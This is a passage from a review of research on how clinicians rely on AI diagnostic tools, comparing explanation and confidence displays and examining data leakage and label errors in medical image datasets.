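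The researchers also combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", which they describe roughly as reliance without verification. It was higher with boxes whether or not the advice was right. But faster agreement doesn't necessarily mean that physicians skipped verification, because looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two films. The physicians didn't rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful.

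When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the tool's reported confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. But the boxes were also tighter at high confidence, so the confidence percentage may not have caused this pattern. Everyone saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than none.

### Written reasons

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include a condition with no explanation. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students, aiming for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 films. For every film the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 films with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The explanations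 came from a real model that had learned to write by training on radiologists' reports.

Accuracy across all the films didn't differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written reason than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. They still ranked the written reason first and the heatmap last. They also thought the model with the heatmap was 17% less accurate than the one with the written reason, although the two were equally accurate.

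Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be partly correct even when the AI's suggestion is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow in the right place but attributes it to the wrong disease. Explanations helped when right suggestions came with accurate explanations and wrong suggestions came with visibly poor ones. In those cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the suggestion alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, a heatmap lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

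A hospital can't sort its explanations this way in advance because it doesn't know which advice will be wrong. The overall result, in which no type of explanation had a significant advantage, is therefore the better guide for choosing a display. Showing both also took longer, averaging 43.1 seconds per film compared with 36.0 for the suggestion alone.

### Two results that seem to conflict

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.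 Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw lists, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, work that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. The physicians saw the AI's prediction with its confidence score, a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction with its confidence score raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four.

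| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Radiologists | Primary care physicians |
| Material | Scans and a case history | One photograph of the skin |
| Comparison | Step-by-step reasoning against a short answer | Written explanation against prediction and confidence |
| AI advice that was right | 80% against 75% | About 79% in both groups |
| Difference in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | +7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) | −8.1 points (−20.7 to 4.4) |

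Chance may partly explain the conflict. Both intervals include gains between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so written reasoning could have the same small benefit in both settings.

The AI's overall error rate can't explain much of the difference between the two experiments, since it was similar in both. But Xu and colleagues used the same predictions for every display, while GPT-4's answers changed with the format. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. When it listed several diagnoses, the first was right in 13. If radiologists always got the one additional case from step-by-step reasoning wrong with wrong advice, and got it right 90% of the time with right advice, that case would add 4.5 points to their accuracy. This is an upper limit, but it is more than half of the 7.2-point gain.

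Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was then about 94% with reasoning, 96% with lists and 90% with short answers, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They argue that this check removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. Reasoning still did better in a second analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. With only four to seven wrong answers per format and 23 to 30 radiologists per group, neither analysis is conclusive.

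The researchers attribute the benefit to radiologists spotting errors more easily when they can follow the reasoning. Their figures don't support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with short answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with short answers. With lists of five diagnoses, the rate was much higher, at 63% to 80%. Such a list may look complete, so a radiologist may not think of a sixth diagnosis.

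The information available in each case probably matters too. In one of the quiz cases, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and others in her liver. GPT-4's reasoning covered each of these facts, and a radiologist could check them against the history. The primary care physicians had no history, not even the patient's age, so a written explanation could add little beyond describing what they could already see. GPT-4V was also writing reasons for another model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

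The effect of the reader's expertise is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues gave 623 lay people the simpler task of telling melanoma from a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
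| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Lay people did best with them overall only because the AI was usually right. Based on these figures, written explanations would lose their advantage over the prediction alone once the AI was wrong about 42% of the time.

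The physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, presents this as evidence that expertise acts as a firewall. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more, which fits that interpretation. However, physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few right answers to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians can resist a persuasive explanation, and Spitzer's radiologists often gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4.

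Written explanations did have one advantage for the physicians, whose confidence in their answers correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had these explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). Physicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

Of the possible reasons for the conflict, the change in GPT-4's accuracy between formats has the most direct evidence. The 7.2 points are therefore a poor estimate of what an explanation adds. To measure that, researchers would have to keep GPT-4's diagnosis the same and change only the text around it.

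### Clinical signs, similar cases and opposing arguments

Concept-based explanations use signs that clinicians already know, which should make them easier to check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its results much as a dermatologist would. Dermatologists trusted it more than conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses, but according to Xu and colleagues, the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy. In a later eye-tracking experiment with similar explanations, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with AI that gave no explanations. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review found 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer, and only three tested how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

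Two prostate MRI experiments allow a rough comparison between types of explanation. Ten radiologists in one experiment found heatmap-style explanations hard to understand and of no clinical use, while seven in the other scored scans more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. Ud Din and colleagues, who review both, note that the designs differed. They also describe another experiment, in which concept scores and prototypes made six readers more confident in the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones.

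The largest experiment on counterfactual images, which are altered to change the AI's answer, had 118 participants. They understood and trusted the AI better with these images than with two kinds of heatmap. None of this shows what clinicians would do, because the participants weren't experts. (The review nevertheless includes them in its total of 861 clinicians, which would otherwise be 743.)

The two displays that protected clinicians from wrong advice are more encouraging, though each was tested on only a few people. Sixteen readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when shown similar past cases. Ten others did better with a "judicial" display, which gives evidence for and against a diagnosis, than with a single prediction. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a highlighted region.

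This explanation is plausible, but comparison alone doesn't seem to be enough. The ChestAId physicians also had to compare two films. They did worse than those shown boxes when the advice was right, and the experiment didn't detect any advantage when it was wrong. In the skin experiment, similar images made lay people slightly more vulnerable to wrong advice than the plain prediction did. In both experiments, every example showed the disease the AI had suggested. A clinician can spot an error from such a display only if the example looks noticeably unlike her patient. A judicial display includes evidence against the diagnosis, which may be why it did better, though ten readers are far too few to establish that. Adding alternatives isn't always enough either, as Spitzer's lists show.

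### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from an ultrasound image of its head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and prototypes from earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the prototypes. The last improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, because everyone completed the stages in the same order.

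Six of the ten did better with the prototypes than with the estimate alone, and four did worse. Changes in average error ranged from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One person whose error fell by 7.1 days said that seeing which areas the model used had increased her trust and understanding. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third called proof of the model's accuracy "as much explanation as I need".

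People who found the explanations helpful generally did improve more, but the researchers couldn't predict who these people would be from their age, clinical experience or earlier opinions of AI. With ten participants, the study could have missed all but the strongest patterns. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye.

Nicolson and colleagues had to define appropriate reliance differently from most researchers, because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right. Under their definition, a clinician should move towards the model's estimate if it is closer to the truth than her own first estimate, and otherwise shouldn't. Suppose the true age is 200 days, she says 195 and the model says 210. If she moves to 203, her error falls from 5 days to 3, but this still counts as overreliance because the model was further off than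 she was and her improvement was luck. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw prototypes. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

### Committing to an answer first

Xu and colleagues tested whether an explanation has less influence on people who have already recorded their own diagnosis. They randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. In one, participants answered, saw the AI's output and answered again. In the other, they answered with the AI's output in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or lay people.

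The researchers did find a difference in deference, counting people as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Among physicians with written explanations, the share of deferential people was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase for any display. Columbia DBMI calls this the firewall's weak point.

The evidence for that is thin. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points represent three or four people. The definition of deference also suits such a hard task poorly, because each physician saw only two or three images with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of these right would miss them all 69% to 78% of the time, and would be counted as deferential. This also weakens the related finding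 that deferential physicians were less accurate without AI, because poor diagnosticians are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they defer to the AI.

In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe suggests requiring users to give a diagnosis before the AI points out other possibilities. Many of the Thai radiologists already preferred to read the film first. But people who commit to an answer may be slow to give it up, like the dermatologists who seldom switched to correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

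Whether this stubbornness does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. If a radiologist is right on 80% of films, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, then in every 1,000 films the AI could correct her on 180 and mislead her on 80. Making her less willing to change her mind would probably do more harm than good. If only half of the AI's flags are right, then in every 1,000 flagged films it could correct her on 100 and mislead her on 400, so reading the films herself first would be much more valuable.

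A hospital could therefore show flags for different findings at different times. In Mardin, almost all the pneumothorax flags were right, but many of the oedema flags were false. It would make sense there to show the pneumothorax flags immediately, especially as the condition can be urgent, and to hold back the oedema flags until the clinician has recorded what she sees.

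## Does showing confidence or uncertainty improve decisions?

If a display reliably showed which oedema flags were doubtful, clinicians could act on the others at once, and the hospital would not have to hold back every flag, including the correct ones. But even when a tool's scores are calibrated, radiologists still have to understand them and combine them sensibly with what they see on the film.

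### Reading a percentage

AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes research by Daniel Morgan's team at the University of Maryland. Given a patient's test results, practitioners frequently thought disease more likely than the published figures justified. The study covered ordinary tests rather than AI scores, but an AI flag is also a test result, so clinicians may well make the same mistake with a score of 0.8, especially if the score is uncalibrated.

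In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists using an AI tool to assess suspicious breast findings reported that a certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap, made them revise their first opinion. At 75% certainty, even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong in one case out of four. Whether a radiologist should defer to the tool at that level depends on how often the radiologist's own first opinion is wrong, which the certainty score doesn't measure.

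### Two opinions of one film

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays and decided whether each needed treatment or follow-up. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's probabilities, and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, a research model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference answers.

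The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and ideally combining the AI's and radiologists' assessments would have raised it to 0.88. Yet on average, seeing the AI's probabilities did not bring the radiologists closer to the reference answers, while seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their estimates were 18% closer to its probabilities when they could see them. Average accuracy stayed flat because gains on some films cancelled losses on others. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved for radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but fell for those who would have been confident that nothing was there.

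To explain this, the researchers measured how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and how much to their own view. They used odds, meaning the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its score is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

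Estimating the weights requires knowing what a radiologist thought of a film without the AI. So 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate, from the unaided readings and the AI's scores, what a perfectly rational reader would have concluded. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the radiologists' actual answers.

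In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also mistakenly treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same film. To see how these two mistakes interact, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 0.25). The AI's score is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. But the AI has mostly responded to the same shadow, so among patients whose films look like this to her, the score is only 1.2 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it.

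| How she uses the AI's score | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.25 | 20% |
| Gives it full weight, as if it were independent | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Gives it half weight (b = 0.5), as if it were independent | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives it full weight, allowing for the overlap | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 | 23% |

The correct probability is 23%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes ends up at 33%, further off than if she had never seen the score. If she orders a CT scan whenever the probability is above 30%, she will order one that the evidence doesn't justify. Automation neglect alone couldn't cause this, because a reader who only underweights good evidence still moves toward the correct probability, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and once in the score. It also makes sense that the clinical history helped, since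 most of it isn't visible on the film.

The reference answers are expert opinion, not confirmed diagnoses, though the results held up under several other definitions of the right answer. The main analysis covers only two broad groups of findings. More importantly for displays, every radiologist who saw the AI's advice saw it as a probability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the advice. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues that did separate them, readers did worse with text and a confidence score than with text alone, but there were only ten readers.

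Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. A less drastic response would be to withhold scores from the middle of the range. Adding a warning to those scores might not be enough, because a probability near 0.5 already signals uncertainty, and radiologists who saw one did worse. Withholding the scores may not fully solve the problem either, because a radiologist who knows the tool's rule can infer from a blank that the score was middling. The experiment did not test blanks, so it is unknown whether they would mislead radiologists less than middling scores do.

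### Doctors who are sure and wrong

Clinicians who can see an AI's confidence could simply follow whoever is more certain, but this works only if their own confidence matches their accuracy. A study in the journal *Radiology* by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital suggests that it doesn't on hard X-rays. גואטה (2026) describes the study in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), on the Israeli news site Ynet. Twenty-eight radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or was normal. On the hardest X-rays, they were right about 37% of the time, while their average confidence was about 80%.

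Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, so the hard films must have looked like the wrong diagnosis, and the clinicians didn't realize they were being misled. Suppose a calibrated AI had been 63% sure of the opposite answer on one of these films. A clinician who was 80% sure and followed the simple rule would have kept her own diagnosis, even though it had only a 37% chance of being right.

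No AI took part in the study, so this is only an inference about how such a display would work. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that AI advice harmed radiologists who were confident that nothing was there. The mix of films probably explains much of the discrepancy. Most ordinary X-rays don't show any given abnormality, so a radiologist who is sure that it is absent is usually right. A set of films chosen to be difficult contains many more cases where she is sure but wrong. The two situations feel the same to her, and a better score for the AI does not improve how well she judges her own accuracy.

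### Lists that grow with doubt

A prediction set shows uncertainty as a list of possible diagnoses instead of a percentage. A long list means that the tool is unsure, and it also gives the user other diagnoses to consider. Three experiments have compared prediction sets with other displays, but only the one on heart tracings had clinicians as participants.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public, recruited online, to identify everyday objects photographed from awkward angles, the emotion in a comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some worked unaided, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set, a list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. In all three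 tasks, people were more accurate with the prediction sets than with the lists of three.

This is a careful comparison, but it doesn't prove that people treated a long list as a warning. For the photographs, the prediction sets contained 1.7 answers on average, which left fewer wrong answers to choose from. Someone who picked at random from the list would also have done better.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets with online participants, who labelled ordinary photographs and photographs degraded with artificial blur, frost or snow. Participants saw either no advice or one of three kinds: the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a prediction set. On ordinary photographs, the sets were no better than the other forms of advice and sometimes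 worse. On the degraded ones, where the model's top answers were much less reliable, participants did better with the sets, especially when the sets were short.

The spoiled photographs are the most relevant to a hospital because they resemble dataset shift. The guarantee behind the sets no longer applied to these photographs, but the sets still contained the right label often enough because they grew on difficult images. The researchers couldn't have assumed this and had to check it. Some sets were too large to be useful in practice, and even among ordinary photographs, about 5% of the sets contained more than 100 labels. The participants were also poor judges of what helped them. When asked what they would pay for the display they had used, they offered similar amounts whichever type it was.

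*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, with advice that gave either one diagnosis or a set of possible diagnoses. The cardiologists used what looked like a working system, but the researchers prepared its advice behind the scenes. Those who saw sets were more accurate, particularly on complex cases, where the difference was 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average cardiologist with sets ahead of about 70% of those with single diagnoses. The benefit was larger for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience, and written explanations added to it.

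These are the most encouraging results for any uncertainty display tested on clinicians. But a set of diagnoses will usually contain the right one more often than a single diagnosis does, so the cardiologists may have benefited from better advice rather than from knowing how uncertain it was. Cresswell and colleagues controlled for this and still found a benefit, though not with clinicians. An experiment that gave cardiologists or radiologists lists of fixed and varying length, equally likely to contain the right diagnosis, would show whether they benefit too. It would also help explain why Spitzer's radiologists so often repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis when it came in a list of five. Those lists were always the same length, so they didn't show when GPT-4 was unsure.

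### Trust ratings and decisions

Several studies from 2026 report that uncertainty displays raise trust. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained a model to outline infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. The software also coloured each part of the scan according to the model's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. Uncertainty tracked error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match), and a threshold set in advance caught 84% of the unreliable outlines in scans from two other hospitals.

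Nine physicians then reviewed 30 scans each, half with the uncertainty map and half without. With the map, their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they finished sooner. The physicians rated the outlines but didn't make a diagnosis or plan an operation, so the study didn't test whether the map improved decisions. Higher average trust isn't clearly an improvement either, because the researchers deliberately chose ten scans with poor outlines, ten with middling outlines and ten with good ones. A useful map should have lowered trust in the poor outlines, and an average over all 30 can't show whether it did. For the five obviously wrong outlines, the map correctly marked the faulty areas in 80% of instances, which is stronger evidence for it than the trust ratings.

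Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had student and qualified radiographers read bone X-rays with heatmaps and with an AI diagnosis that included a percentage confidence. Their reported trust in AI fell from its starting level, but their accuracy mostly improved. It did not improve when students read abnormal X-rays or, more predictably, when the AI was wrong.

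People can also distrust a number and still let it change what they do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description ended with an estimated risk of cancer, supposedly from an AI, and a sentence interpreting it. In about half of the cases, the estimate was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

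| Residents | Right management, right estimate | Right management, wrong estimate | Confidence in right estimates (1–5) | Confidence in wrong estimates (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates but still made worse decisions when they saw them. When the case was a cancer and the AI put the risk too low, these residents chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates the lowest possible rating and hardly changed their decisions.

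Each group had only ten residents, and they read reports instead of images. A written description already lists the signs, which probably made it easier for the advanced residents to see that a risk such as 10% didn't fit. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had to find the signs themselves, and wrong advice misled them much more. The residents also always had an AI estimate, so the figures compare good estimates with bad ones and don't measure the effect of showing an estimate at all.

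The wrong estimates in that experiment had no mark of uncertainty. In the expert test by Wang and colleagues, the predictions came with uncertainty scores, and five medical experts still accepted 12 of 30 wrong ones. Explaining which features caused the uncertainty made the experts more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong ones than the scores alone did. This is better than a general rise in trust, which would include wrong predictions. But a test with five experts and 30 wrong predictions gives only a rough estimate of how often experts accept wrong predictions, and a change in confidence does not necessarily change a decision.

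### When the tool is confident and wrong

A confidence score is least useful when the tool gives a wrong answer a high score, because the clinician then has a reason to accept the error. Even with perfect calibration, 50 of every 1,000 flags scored at 0.95 are false, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the other 950.

An uncertainty display may even make confident errors harder to catch, because time spent on doubtful cases leaves less for the others. Suppose AI advice is wrong in 10 out of 100 cases, and a clinician without a display notices half of the errors. With a display that marks uncertain cases, she notices 80% of the errors in marked cases but only 20% in the rest, which she checks less carefully.

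| Where the 10 errors are | Caught without the display | Caught with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in marked cases, 3 in unmarked | 5 | 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2 |
| 3 in marked cases, 7 in unmarked | 5 | 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8 |

With these rates, the display helps only if it marks more than half of the errors. A tool could meet that condition when the hospital buys it and fail after the hospital changes scanners, without any change on the screen. The rates are invented, and researchers have rarely measured how much clinicians relax when a tool shows high confidence. The physicians in the spinal study worked faster with the uncertainty maps, but they could have been either more efficient or less careful.

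Chatbots that read medical images add a further difficulty because they can give persuasive reasons for wrong answers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul, in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases with suggestions from OpenAI models. Readers handled the advice better when the model was more confident, so its confidence was somewhat informative. But better-written reasons made them more likely to accept both right and wrong suggestions. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking type of tumour for a sarcoma and gave a well-argued reason. Four of the five readers who saw it agreed. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

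The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test that scores confidence directly. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". The best model scored 758 out of 2,000, and a panel of radiologists scored 988.7. The models date from summer 2026 and already have successors, so the gap may have closed. The radiologists scored less than half of the maximum, which fits the Israeli finding that people also misjudge their certainty.

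A display can warn users of a confident error only if it includes information that isn't already in the confidence score. One source is the tool's record on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, although they didn't report understanding the system any better. This information was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions.

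Showing a tool's accuracy on similar past cases could help radiologists decide when to doubt it. For example, a tool might give a bedside X-ray of an elderly patient a score of 0.95 for pneumothorax. Across all films with such scores, the tool is right 95% of the time. But among the 40 most similar past films, many of them with skin folds that look like the edge of a collapsed lung, it was right on only 22, or 55%. A radiologist who sees the 55% figure has a specific reason to check for a skin fold. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had only the equivalent of the 95% figure, along with 50 sample outputs, before they started.

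Gurney and colleagues draw lessons for physicians, but their abstract doesn't identify the participants as clinicians, so the result needs repeating with radiologists and real films. If a local record shows a rate of 55% in 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. For rare conditions, there may be no similar cases. The record also depends on how the software measures similarity. If it uses the diagnostic network's own internal values, it may group films by the same shortcut that caused the error.

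Another possible source is a separate check for unfamiliar films. The method by Wang and colleagues trains an extra network to rebuild the patient's data from the diagnostic network's internal summary. If the rebuilt data differ greatly from the original, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. This check can raise a warning even when the score is close to 0 or 1, which entropy can't do.

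The results so far are mixed. On lung cancer data, 0.8% of the predictions that the new method rated most certain were wrong, compared with 2.6% for entropy. On bowel cancer data, the error rates were 1.6% for the new method and zero for entropy. These rates look low partly because fewer than 3% of the people in either dataset had cancer, so a model that called everyone healthy would almost always be right. A hospital would need to know how many cancers the tool confidently missed, which an average over mostly healthy people can hide.

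A hospital that uses such a check should probably display the result as a separate message, such as "unlike the training images", rather than as a small reduction in the score, because a radiologist who sees 0.91 instead of 0.98 has no reason to look again. The check still can't catch a confident error on a film that resembles the training data and has no history of problems. The main protection against those errors is a radiologist who forms her own view before seeing the score, but this sometimes fails too, as it did with the hard bone films.

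## Do training-data records reveal faults that accuracy tests miss?

Some of the errors that a model makes confidently and radiologists miss come from faults in the training data, and a good test score doesn't rule these faults out. Developers often test a model on films held back from the same collection they used for training, so a fault that runs through the whole collection can raise the score instead of lowering it.

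### The same patient in training and test

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports that 43% of patients in the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays have more than one film, and that these patients account for 84% of the films. If a developer randomly assigns individual films from such a collection to training and test sets, many test patients will also be in the training data (data leakage), and a model can score well by recognising them.

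Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) show in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* how much patient overlap between development and test data can inflate a score. They audited a benchmark of 29,083 X-rays from 10,479 patients at a Boston hospital. Each film came with 11 facts from the patient's health record, such as age, temperature and smoking, and models had to predict eight diagnoses. The measure was F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, giving sensitivity more weight. The best model scored 0.737. But models using the health-record facts scored 0.930 on patients whose other films had been available during development and only 0.322 on new patients, which is less than the 0.335 they would have scored by flagging every new patient for every disease.

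The leak came from the health records, not the images. In the benchmark, all of a patient's films had the same 11 facts and the same diagnoses, copied from one set of each, so the facts together were almost enough to identify the patient. Without learning anything, a lookup table that found a film with identical facts and copied its diagnoses scored 0.717.

Splitting the collection by patient prevents this, but developers can do so only if they know which films came from the same patient. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) compared test images in a public brain MRI collection, which lacked patient numbers, with an earlier release that still had them. It could trace only 201 of the 1,600 test images, but 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Hashes wouldn't have found this overlap, because the slices are different images. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap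 Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found no exact copies in its collection, but slices from one patient could still end up in both the training and test sets.

Leakage doesn't always matter this much. On four versions of eye-scan datasets, *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) found that splitting the data by image instead of by patient or scan raised the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.07 to 0.43. (The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.) The study also looked for leaks by training networks on random labels, since a high test score then can't reflect medical knowledge. The results pointed to a probable leak in one dataset but weren't conclusive. Running the model at a hospital that supplied none of the data is a surer test and needs no patient identifiers.

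### Labels that software took from reports

Labelling 100,000 films by hand is expensive, so the builders of public collections have used software that searches radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. The software can misread the reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) show a film that the software labelled as pneumonia even though the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

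Systematic errors are especially dangerous because the test films contain them too. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found that 86% of the NIH films labelled "emphysema" showed subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin), not the lung disease. A model that detected only air under the skin would seem to catch 86% of emphysema cases in a test on these films, but could miss every patient with the lung disease.

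Oakden-Rayner checked 50 films for each label. The table shows the share of labels that were right under two standards. The first accepted any label the film could plausibly support, and the second was closer to clinical practice.

| Label | Developers' figure | Radiologist, lenient | Radiologist, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
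| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not given | 14% | 10% |

The pneumothorax labels look reliable, but 80% of the films with that label showed a chest drain, and often no other sign of the condition. Among those without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right, although that figure is probably based on about ten films. One radiologist did all the relabelling from reduced copies of the images, so the exact percentages are uncertain. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the confusion over emphysema.

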